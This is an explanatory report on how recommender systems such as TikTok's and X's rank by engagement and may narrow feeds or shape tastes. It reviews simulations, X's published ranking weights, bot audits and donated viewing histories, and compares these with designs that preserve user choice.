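# How recommender systems reinforce what users do, and how designs that preserve user choice compare

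## What does it mean for a system to amplify behaviour or to preserve choice?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a pool too large to browse. Such systems arrange social media feeds, pick the next video on YouTube and fill the front pages of online shops and streaming services. Most large ones learn from what people do, so they may mainly give people more of what already dominates their use. Regulators and courts have begun to act on that concern. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, report that the European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design the following month.

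A person might open a video app one evening, watch four fitness videos, two of them to the end, and find the feed full of fitness videos the next day. The app has recorded the clicks, the watch time and the return visit. These are all forms of engagement, as are likes and replies. Watching to the end is an implicit signal, which is behaviour that the system treats as a preference although the person never stated one. An explicit signal is a deliberate message to the system, such as pressing "Not interested" under a fifth video.

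Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe the usual route from those signals to the next day's feed. The platform removes items that break its rules. A cheap, rough filter then cuts what may be billions of items down to a shortlist, a ranking model scores each item on it, and a last pass reorders the result for variety. In the traditional design the score is a weighted sum of predictions:

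score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this person will take that action on this item, and the platform's engineers set the weights. Engagement ranking means ordering items by predictions like these. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction to how similar people have responded to similar posts. After watching four fitness videos, the viewer resembles other people who watch them, so whatever held those people's attention moves up the feed.

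### A narrower feed, changed behaviour, changed preferences

People who complain about such a feed may mean that it has narrowed to fewer subjects, that their behaviour has changed and they spend more time on fitness videos, or that their preferences have changed and fitness appeals to them more than it used to. Each claim needs its own evidence. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) makes much the same distinction between what a platform shows, what people engage with and what they think. A feedback loop in the paper's sense involves all three. People pick some kinds of item over others, the system shows more of those kinds, people's tastes drift towards what they are shown, and they then pick even more selectively.

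One of these claims can be true while another is false. A viewer who picks videos at random will watch more fitness videos when the feed contains more of them, even if their taste doesn't change. Another viewer will scroll past every new video, so the feed narrows but nothing else changes. The software determines only how engagement affects what the feed shows; the other steps depend on psychology and the rest of a person's life. In 2023, Stray and colleagues judged that each step probably occurs in some form, with effects that may be small and vary by context. But researchers had measured the steps in such different ways that nobody could combine the results into a complete loop. Stray and colleagues argued that doing so would require separate experiments on each step, all using the same measures.

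Preferences are the hardest of these to study. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference broadly, as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. They point out that people often start doing something and only then come to like it. Usage logs therefore fit several explanations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, name three that are hard to tell apart: the system has learned more about its users, the users have changed, or the system has trained them to behave in ways that raise its score.

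People may also welcome some changes to their preferences. One of those two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, which is an example of what they call a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. They argue that nobody can tell a welcome shift from a manipulative one without knowing the person's meta-preferences. For example, a feed full of exercise may please someone who is trying to learn to enjoy it but harm someone with an eating disorder.

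### Amplified compared with what?

Suppose fitness now takes up 40 of every 100 places in the viewer's feed. Whether the app has amplified fitness depends on what that share is compared with, as some invented figures show.

| Baseline | Fitness videos per 100 | Ratio of the feed to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | 10 | 4.0 |
| The most popular videos, the same for everyone | 20 | 2.0 |
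| What the person chose to watch last month | 50 | 0.8 |

Used carefully, "amplification" means showing more of something than a named baseline would show. It can't be quantified without that baseline, because the same feed can quadruple the amount of fitness content, double it or cut it by a fifth, depending on the baseline chosen.

Much public argument uses "amplification" more loosely. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, reviewed proposed laws and policy papers and found three senses of the term. One is the comparison just described. In another, "amplified" means little more than "shown". Attention is limited, so showing one item displaces another, and a platform therefore amplifies whatever it carries. Seth Lazar's *Lecture II* (2024) grants that amplification is hard to define because it presupposes a baseline, and adopts a version of this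 second sense, with a scale from zero to one. The third sense concerns users' control. A platform amplifies an item when it shows the item to people who did not ask for it, or gives them no way to see why it appeared. This is close to what many users object to, but it also covers much that they value, since people often use recommender systems to find things they did not know to ask for.

When Twitter, now X, introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1 percent of users on a chronological feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. This gave researchers an unusually clean comparison. They could divide the reach of a set of tweets among users with ranking by its reach among users without it. Few platforms have such a group, and on Spotify or YouTube a chronological list of every new item would be useless. Even where a chronological feed is workable, it favours accounts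 that post often and does nothing to limit spam.

Lum and Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, identify a subtler problem with using a chronological feed as the baseline. The feed draws on the accounts a person follows, and the platform recommended many of those accounts. They simulated 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution and let the ranking favour an arbitrary group for 50 rounds, while users had a 5 percent chance of following each account they saw. They then measured amplification against a chronological feed. When the later boost was small, the favoured accounts' measured amplification was below one, as if the system were suppressing them, because the chronological feed already reflected the earlier favouring.

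A person's own past choices are a more informative baseline for measuring reinforcement. A ratio above one against this baseline means that the feed exaggerates what the person already does, which a runaway loop would require. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses this type of baseline and finds that personalised recommenders amplified sensitive content less than simple non-personalised ones did. However, past choices are not a neutral baseline either, because earlier recommendations influenced them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by counting a topic as amplified when the people who systematically consume it get little value from it. That definition requires knowing what people value, which cannot be determined from a log of their viewing.

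### What people do and what they say they want

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. If someone watches fitness videos at midnight, their behaviour suggests they want fitness videos, but they might say the next morning that they had wanted to sleep.

Behaviour can mislead about what people want, partly because it depends on the options and on how the platform presents them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Meta document from 2021 that came from a court case. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72 percent did so, but when hiding was the default, 35 percent left it on. It is hard to read either figure as what people really want. Behaviour can also mislead because people act on impulse.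 Moehring and colleagues borrow the example of a party guest who hopes to eat more healthily but finishes a whole bowl of potato chips, which the host then refills on seeing it empty.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, because they misreport their preferences and the wording of a question sways them. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes you angry often gets a significantly different answer from asking whether it would make people angry, and that they struggle to get anything but fours and fives on five-point scales. Some writers therefore aim for considered preferences, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Nobody observes these preferences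 directly. Surveys and deliberate settings probably come closer to them than scrolling does, though people can fill in a survey carelessly or write a long comment in anger.

A platform funded by advertising has good reason to measure behaviour first, because more time in the app means more advertisements on screen and more data for targeting them. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's science service, likewise traces the practice of maximising engagement to the business model. Behaviour is also technically useful because an algorithm has to choose what to show one person at one moment. A click or a swipe can indicate within seconds whether that choice was right, which annual revenue and lasting satisfaction cannot do.

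### The case for ranking by engagement

Recommender systems collect far more data on behaviour than explicit feedback. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs up or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed watches. Surveys cover only a small sample of users and items, so a model has to predict the missing answers.

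Behaviour is also fairly hard to fake, at least for one ordinary viewer, because recording an hour of watching takes an hour. It can still be manipulated, since creators beg for likes and groups can coordinate their activity.

What people do often shows what they like. In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), the recommender systems researcher Jonathan Stray argues that someone who returns to a product for months or years is getting something out of it, and that people spend more time on what matters to them. Personalisation can also find things that no general list would include. Narayanan lives in Princeton, which is too small to support an account devoted to its restaurants, but TikTok can pick out the occasional Princeton restaurant video from accounts that mostly cover other subjects.

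Engagement also includes different kinds of action. Bookmarking a video or writing a long comment takes more thought than letting the next one play, and workshop participants from seven platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that such active engagement tends to better predict whether people will keep coming back. Platforms also add other terms to the formula, such as predicted quality. The serious objection therefore applies only to some uses of engagement. A click is ambiguous, and a system that learns mostly from the quickest, least reflective actions will tend to cater to the moods in which people perform them.

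### Five moments at which a person can decide

A choice-preserving design lets people choose, correct, pause or leave, and keeps their decision in effect. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), describes the opposite, addictive design, as practices intended to make people use a service longer, more often or more intensively than they otherwise might choose. That definition also relies on an unstated baseline of how much people would choose to use the service without those practices. The fitness viewer could make a decision at five moments.

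- Choosing a feed. The viewer might want the ranked feed, a chronological one, or a non-profiled feed, which does not draw on a profile of the user and which EU law requires very large platforms to offer. Keeping to the decision means that the app opens on the same feed tomorrow.
- Correcting it. The viewer presses "Not interested" and fitness videos become rarer. How many presses that takes matters. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses a measure called Barrier-to-Exit for the effort a person must make to show a recommender system that their preferences have changed.
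- Stating aims for it. Instead of reacting to items one by one, the viewer says in advance what the feed is for: beginners' strength training, say, and nothing about dieting.
- Pausing. The viewer sets a daily limit, takes a week off or mutes notifications, and the app does not try to win the time back.
- Leaving. This covers closing the app for the night, ending a conversation with a chatbot and deleting an account.

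The most important condition is that the system keeps to the user's decision. A button that records a press but changes nothing offers no choice, however easy it is to find. Even a good control can go unused. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of people use the ranking controls, so the defaults have a large effect on what people see. A design that preserves choice can still include engagement ranking, because a person may compare the feeds, pick the one ranked by engagement and be content with it.

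### How researchers test these claims

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. Because the script fixes the behaviour, any difference between two otherwise identical accounts points to the system's response. But the accounts have no tastes that recommendations could change, and a bot that keeps watching one subject indefinitely can be shown more of it than a real person would be.

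In data donation, real users download their usage records and give them to researchers. The records can show months of actual viewing alongside what the feed offered. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone whether the feed changed what people watched or adjusted to it, and people who volunteer their data may differ from those who do not.

A randomised field experiment randomly assigns real users to different designs and compares the groups, so a difference larger than chance would explain comes from the design. Of these methods, it gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but it usually misses slow changes and effects on creators or friends. The system may also learn from the experiment itself. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign for a social good changed what the recommender learned and left the platform more engaging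 afterwards.

Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. If daily use averages 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 40, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 4 minutes. Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 at the usual significance threshold, so a null result from a few hundred volunteers is weak evidence that a ranking change has no effect.

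Many experiments also report an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chronological feed and 400 of them switch straight back. If the 600 who stay use the app 10 minutes less a day and the others do not change, the intention-to-treat effect is a fall of 6 minutes a day. That is the right figure for a regulator who wants to know the effect of a new default, but it understates the effect on people who keep the feed.

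## How can ranking by engagement turn a slight preference into most of a feed?

X publishes the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can see how a post gets from the pool of candidates to the screen. X (2026) describes each step in the notes to its May release, and in August the company added the weights it uses in production.

### From a viewing history to a ranked feed

When someone opens the app, the software fetches their recent engagement and the list of accounts they follow, then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. A retrieval model finds others by converting the person's history into a list of numbers, converting each post into a list of the same length, and picking the posts whose numbers best match the person's. A history full of fitness videos produces numbers close to those of fitness videos. Only these candidates are scored and ranked,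 so the feed can narrow before ranking begins.

Filters remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. A ranking model then estimates how likely the person is to take various actions on each remaining post. The May release names 15 actions, from liking a post to reporting it. The post's score is again a weighted sum of these estimates. The model learns what makes a post relevant from engagement histories, which replace the rules X's engineers used to write by hand.

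*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the August weights for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The table applies five of them to a post with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Invented probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | +0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | +0.0200 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | +0.0100 |
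| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
| Total | | | +0.0237 |

After the release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score. In the table, the report term subtracts less than a quarter of what the like term adds. "Not interested" has a larger effect there. If its probability doubled to one in a thousand, the post would lose about nine-tenths of its score.

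These weights change often. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, an X user's reading of the code from around the start of December 2026, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, after four increases in the penalty since August. A reply was worth 27 retweets in the 2023 code, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, but only five in August 2026. Each change alters which behaviour counts as evidence of a preference, and how strongly.

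The ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a tenth fitness video gets the same score as it would if it were the only one. Any variety has to come from later adjustments. The August code lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, to as little as a quarter of the original, but this doesn't stop ten fitness accounts from supplying one video each. The code also cuts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow by a quarter. A last pass reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike.

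The app then logs what the person did with the posts it showed, but it can't log what they would have done with the rest. The next request includes this new history, so last night's viewing changes today's estimates even if the model stays the same. Engineers also retrain models on everyone's logs, so a temporary campaign can alter recommendations after it ends. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of X's code, concludes that engaging with different things should change the pool of candidates, although the model also keeps a more lasting representation of each user.

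### A narrower feed with no change in taste

Suppose an app has only two topics, A and B. A viewer watches 60 percent of the A items and 50 percent of the B items to the end, and these rates never change. The feed starts with 50 of each, so the viewer finishes 30 A items and 25 B items. If the app now divides the next feed in proportion to those counts, A gets 30/55 of it, or 54.5 percent. In the next round the viewer still slightly prefers A and also has more of it to watch, so its share rises to 59 percent. The odds of A, meaning its share divided by B's, grow by the same factor every time:

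odds after n rounds = starting odds × (0.6 / 0.5)ⁿ = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

The table compares this rule with two alternatives.

| Round | Shares follow engagement counts | Same, but a fifth of slots always split evenly | Shares follow engagement divided by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 61.8% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
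| 20 | 97.5% | 65.8% | 54.5% |

Topic A gets more completed views partly because the viewer likes it more and partly because the app showed more of it, but a ranking based on raw counts treats the whole difference as taste. A feed can therefore fill up with one topic even if the viewer's taste doesn't change.

Even if Topic A starts with only 10 percent of the feed, it reaches 41 percent after 10 rounds and 81 percent after 20. So the loop reinforces whichever topic gets the most engagement per item, even if another topic currently fills most of the feed. The speed depends on how long a round lasts, which could be a day or a month, and on the gap between the two topics' engagement rates. If the rates are 51 and 50 percent, Topic A needs about 92 rounds to reach the 86 percent share it reached in 10 rounds in the earlier example.

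The viewer finishes 55 of every 100 items at the start and just under 60 after 20 rounds. That is a small gain for the viewer, but it gives the platform nearly 9 percent more completed views, which is reason enough to keep the rule.

Exploration means showing some items for a reason other than their predicted engagement. In the table's middle rule, a fifth of the slots always goes half to A and half to B, which stops the growth at the share s that solves

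s = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

The answer is about 66 percent. At that point the viewer finishes between 56 and 57 items per 100, so the platform loses about three completed views per 100 items by exploring. X does something similar for authors. The August code lifts some new posts from small accounts to roughly 15th or 16th place in the feed, where they can collect engagement they might otherwise never get. But the new authors this introduces may all post about fitness.

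Exposure correction divides the engagement with each topic by the number of times the app showed it. Thirty views out of 50 showings and 60 out of 100 both give 0.6, so extra showings are no longer mistaken for a stronger preference. But the correction needs enough data. If B has already shrunk to three items in a feed of 100, there is a one-in-eight chance that the viewer finishes none of them, which would make B's measured appeal zero. An app that acted on this figure would drop B and collect no more data that could reveal the mistake. Exposure correction therefore works best alongside exploration, which continues to provide that data.

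The steady 54.5 percent also depends on assigning slots in proportion to the corrected rates. Most rankers, including X's, instead sort items by score and show the top of the list. The probabilities in X's formula are already rates per showing, but sorting can still turn a small difference in rates into a large difference in shares. If every A item scored 0.6 and every B item scored 0.5, A items would fill the whole feed in the first round, without any feedback loop.

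Real items vary in score, which weakens this effect, but less than one might expect. Suppose the pool holds equal numbers of A and B items, whose scores follow bell curves centered on 0.6 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A then makes up about 87 percent of the top tenth of the pool and 95 percent of the top hundredth. A feed that picks a few dozen posts from many thousands chooses from the very top of the pool. How far a feed narrows therefore depends on how the system updates its estimates and uses them to select items, as well as on the viewer's taste.

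The example also leaves out boredom. If the viewer tired of A as it filled the feed, and A's completion rate fell to 50 percent, the odds would stop growing. The main issue in models where tastes change is whether people tire of what they see often or come to like it more.

### When recommendations also change tastes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind represented a simulated user's interest in each item as a number with no upper or lower limit. The higher the number, the more likely the user is to click. Each time the system shows an item, the user's interest in it can rise or fall. The researchers call interest "degenerate" if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began, towards obsession or aversion.

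They proved two versions of this result for an item that the system shows forever. In the weak version, interest eventually passes every limit but may come back. This requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below it. A purely random walk also meets those conditions, so little about the weak version is specific to recommendation.

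In the strong version, interest goes off towards one extreme and stays there. The proof requires steps of limited size and, once interest is strong enough in either direction, an average push further out that never fades below some fixed amount. That last assumption does most of the work, and it rules out anyone who eventually has enough of a subject. A simpler equation in the same paper shows how much depends on it:

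next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

Interest almost always grows or falls without limit when k is positive, but settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0, however often the system shows the item. Nobody knows which values of k describe real viewers, and they may well differ by subject.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated the runaway case with five recommender systems, each showing five of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. One system recommended at random, two had perfect knowledge of the user, and two were standard learning algorithms that balance trying other items against showing what has worked so far. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly.

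One of the learning algorithms, UCB, scores an item by its clicks per showing and adds a bonus if the system has rarely shown it. The feed still narrowed, even though this method combines exposure correction with exploration. Exposure correction worked in the earlier example because tastes were fixed. Here the click rate itself rises with exposure, so measuring it accurately still leads the system to favor the same items. A little random noise even made the narrowing worse for a system that knew the user's interests exactly, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the narrowing.

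The paper recommends continuous random exploration and a pool of candidates that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to be recommended forever. UCB stopped the runaway even when the pool grew more slowly. The two systems with perfect knowledge did not stop it at any growth rate tested.

For individual posts, a platform like X already more or less follows this advice, since it filters out posts people have seen and drops any older than 48 hours. But the paper's "items" can also be categories, and new categories appear far less often than new posts. A feed can therefore keep showing fitness videos for years, even if each video is new.

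In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook objected that Jiang and colleagues had not modelled how a system chooses what to show and had treated items as unrelated. In practice, a person's reaction to one workout video changes the predictions for similar videos. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists gives a score, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of a like.

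The key assumption about drift is that when an item's score is positive, the user's true chance of liking it is slightly higher than the system predicts, and when the score is negative, it is slightly lower. This gap shrinks for very strong likes and dislikes. When the system learns from the user's reaction to an item with a positive score, it raises its prediction, but by assumption the user's true chance of liking the item is still slightly higher. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the predictions can stay constant only if the system attributes no preferences to the user at all, and that any departure from that state keeps growing, though their proof does not establish how fast.

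This drift assumption is stronger than it looks, because it ties a person's real taste to the system's current estimate. If the system wrongly gives jazz a low score, the model assumes that the user's actual liking for jazz is low too. It therefore excludes people with firm tastes that the system hasn't discovered, as well as people who get bored. The theorem shows what follows if people drift towards their recommendations, but it doesn't show whether they do.

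In one of the simulations, a small class of items stood in for problematic content, and the simulated users had tastes that leaned towards it. The researchers cut this class from 1 percent of all items to 0.1 percent, but the chance of recommending it still rose as users interacted with the system, because ordinary items that resembled it led to it. Removing most of a category may therefore not be enough to keep it out of the feeds of those most drawn to it. Updating the system's model of the user more slowly did reduce the narrowing.

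Facebook's team couldn't easily change the learning rate of a live system, so they tested a blunter remedy on video recommendations. They picked users for whom borderline nudity had made up an average of more than 25 percent of the videos they were shown over a week. For the treatment group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The experiment ran for three weeks with about 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent overall.

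Showing these users less of the kind of video they had been getting led to more engagement, which is good evidence that the ranking had been showing them more of it than was best even for engagement. The result is much weaker evidence for the theory of drifting tastes, because the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed. The same thing could happen with fixed tastes, for example if people clicked on those videos but interacted less with everything else afterwards.

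### When each person's variety and everyone's variety diverge

These models follow one user at a time, so they can't show whether people become more alike. Some earlier research found that recommender systems widen the range of items each person consumes but concentrate the whole population's consumption on fewer items, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. For example, if ten shoppers each buy only their favourite product, a different one for each shopper, and a recommender leads them all to also buy the same coffee, each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all sales.

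Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, looked for this pattern in simulations based on real data, covering purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They ran eight recommendation algorithms for two simulated years, retraining them every month. For each purchase or listen, a simulated user either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the probability of picking from the list, which they call the adoption rate, from 0 to 1.

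The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all of it. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates listened much more evenly than those with lower rates. On Amazon, the individual differences were small, but collective concentration generally rose with adoption. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in the researchers' example, rose 36 percent, while purchases of electrical outlets fell 86 percent.

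The choice of algorithm made a large difference. In an initial accuracy test on the Amazon data, SpectralCF recommended less than 2 percent of the items, while ItemKNN recommended 61 percent. ItemKNN is an older method that suggests items similar to a person's past purchases. It also sent more purchases to less popular products in the simulation. How much users collectively concentrate on the same items therefore depends partly on design, and a platform can measure this before launch.

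Individual Gini scores cover only the items a person has already consumed, so someone who plays only two artists, equally often, gets a perfect score. On Last.fm, SpectralCF made individual listening more even without bringing artists many new listeners, so Barlacchi and colleagues interpret the change as people spreading their attention differently over familiar music.

The paper's main claim is that individual diversity falls over time, so the apparent gain from recommendations is illusory. On both datasets, diversity fell month after month at every adoption rate tested. But those rates include zero, and if diversity also falls for simulated users who never follow a recommendation, the recommender can't be the only cause. Isolating its effect requires comparing users with different adoption rates at the same date, and on Last.fm that comparison favours recommendation.

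Much of the decline may come from the habit built into how the simulated users choose without a recommender. The model draws 40 percent of their options from the items they have consumed most, 40 percent from what is popular with everyone, and 20 percent from items new to them. Different proportions could change how much these users narrow their consumption on their own, and therefore whether following recommendations appears to widen or narrow it.

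## Do feeds in use reinforce what people already watch?

Simulations can show how a feed might narrow, but whether real feeds do depends on how people behave and what companies have built. Researchers have looked most closely at TikTok, where software chooses nearly every video on the main feed, the For You page.

### How much of a TikTok feed follows earlier behaviour

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analysed TikTok histories that 347 users had obtained under EU data protection law and donated. They kept the 220 people with at least 1,000 recommended videos and labelled each person's first 1,000. A video counted as "exploit" if it had any of seven links to something the person had already seen or done, and as "explore" otherwise. For example, an "exploit" video might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person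 had liked or watched to the end, or come from a creator who had already appeared among those 50.

Some videos share hashtags by chance. To measure this, the researchers shuffled videos between users and applied the same rules, which labelled about 20 percent of the shuffled videos as exploit, compared with a little over half in the real histories. They therefore estimate that TikTok personalised between 30 and 50 percent of the videos. The lower figure subtracts the 20 points expected by chance, which is slightly too much because a personalised video can also match by chance. If half the videos matched, allowing for this overlap gives about 38 percent.

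The share was only 31 percent for five bots that the team ran as a comparison. One bot skipped everything, one watched everything to the end, and the other three did some of their watching, liking and following at random, so TikTok had no consistent interest to learn from. Part of the gap between bots and people also comes from how the videos were labeled, because a bot that never finishes, likes or follows anything can meet only one of the seven conditions, a repeated creator.

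TikTok bots with different fixed interests get very different feeds. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024, most for about a week and about 3,000 videos each. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the bot's interest. If it did, the bot liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the bot moved on after 5 to 10 percent of the running time. Gaming videos made up 67 percent of what the gaming bots saw, and food videos made up 52 percent of what the food bots saw. The share of matching videos usually began to rise within the first 200 videos.

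TikTok removed the neutral accounts meant to provide a baseline, so Baumann and colleagues compared the two kinds of bot with each other. Food made up 2 to 4 percent of several gaming bots' feeds, which is probably less than a neutral account would have seen, since gaming filled more than half of those feeds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit that included a baseline account, found that cooking made up 44.5 percent of the feed for an account that showed interest in it, compared with 8.5 percent for the baseline.

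The bots that responded to gaming and food videos in the same way ended up with feeds that were about 49 percent gaming and 18 percent food, so their behaviour can't explain the difference. TikTok may have had more gaming videos to offer, or have recognised them more easily. A feed can thus show a person more of one interest than another even if they respond to both equally.

In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) tested how readily the feed in TikTok's phone app responds to automated likes and skips. Their software transcribed each video's audio, classified its subject, liked videos that were on topic and skipped the rest. It continued for at least 100 videos, until it had liked four of the last ten, and then scrolled through 50 more without liking any. After about 100 videos, an account steered towards pets had received three times as many pet videos as a control account that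 only scrolled, and one steered towards sport had received twice as many sports videos. Both feeds stayed on topic during the final 50.

Trying to steer an account towards sad videos, whatever their subject, made no visible difference. But steering towards sad videos about mental health made them about twice as common as in the control feed, and three times as common by the end. The experiment shows that steering is possible, but only roughly how strong it is, because each test used one account and the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the videos in a manual check. The tests used the fixed rule because the full design's learning agent, which works out which actions steer the feed fastest, would have taken too long to run on TikTok.

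A bot's result therefore depends heavily on its script, and most people presumably fall between the random bots and the single-minded ones. The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because Vombatkere and colleagues counted any link to earlier behaviour, while the other audits counted a single topic.

### Which actions steer the feed

To see what drives personalisation, Vombatkere and colleagues compared the users with the most exploit videos to those with the fewest. The most personalised group had liked 14 percent of their videos, against 3 percent in the other group, and 30 percent of their videos came from accounts they followed, against 2 percent. The groups differed much less in how much of the average video they watched, at 93 percent and 84 percent. The researchers concluded that following and liking matter most. However, their "exploit" label already depends on likes and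 follows, so people who like many videos will have more exploit videos almost by definition. The comparison therefore can't show how TikTok weighs these actions.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate this work and an older bot audit that had also found following to be the strongest signal. In January and February 2025, more than three years after the older audit, they ran pairs of new accounts that differed in one respect, such as whether they liked videos about certain subjects. This time, watching had the strongest effect. Following came second, and liking videos at random seemed to make TikTok explore more.

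TikTok may have changed its system in the meantime, but the replication also found that small choices in the method could alter the result. Watching videos of interest twice had little more effect than watching them once, while watching them four times had a large effect. The apparent importance of location also depended on how similarity was measured. On a strict comparison of hashtags, the feeds of US accounts were roughly ten times as similar to one another as to most feeds in other countries. On a looser comparison, they were 80 to 90 percent similar to one another and about 65 percent similar to most feeds in other countries.

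Mosnar and colleagues also requested the bots' data from TikTok. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts were missing the likes and follows made through the website. Real accounts that used only the website had the same gap. Liking may have seemed to have little effect in 2025 simply because TikTok never recorded the likes.

Donated histories of people's app use avoid that problem. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) examined about 83,000 likes from such histories and compared each liked video with those before and after it. The 10 videos after a like resembled the liked video less than the 10 before it did, although many users believe that a like immediately brings more of the same. The difference was smaller for the nearest 50 and 100 videos. People may be more inclined to like a video after a run of similar ones, or TikTok may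 try out more new kinds of video after a like.

These comparisons rule out a strong immediate effect, but likes could still matter over days or weeks. TikTok's website loads 5 to 11 videos at a time. If the app works similarly, a like can't change the videos already loaded. The histories also don't show what would have come next if the person had not pressed like.

### Whether the feed keeps narrowing

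A runaway loop would make a feed more concentrated over time, so showing that a feed follows behaviour isn't enough to prove that a loop exists. In the histories that Vombatkere and colleagues studied, the exploit share rose at first, partly because the earliest videos had few earlier ones to match, and then stayed roughly level from about the 100th video to the 1,000th. About a third of the gaming bots' videos remained off topic, even though the bots kept favouring games throughout. Both results suggest that TikTok keeps some variety in the feed.

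The best evidence on longer periods comes from Masood and colleagues, who collected the viewing histories of 100 people who saw an average of 332 videos a day. The researchers used a video-analysis model to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters by their sound and images. On a typical day, a person received videos from about 52 clusters but spent half their viewing time on just five. About four of those five changed from one day to the next. Over roughly six months, the median person's top five clusters accounted for only 21 percent of viewing time, and daily viewing did not become more concentrated.

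People thus watched a narrow selection each day, but that selection kept changing, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that narrows to one subject. But some of the clusters reflect format as much as subject, such as one of people talking into microphones and another of street interviews. A fitness fan could watch fitness videos in several clusters, so the subjects probably changed less than the clusters did. The donors were also established users, so any early narrowing could have happened before these records began. The feeds of Baumann and colleagues' bots usually changed within 200 videos, which is fewer than the average donor watched in a day.

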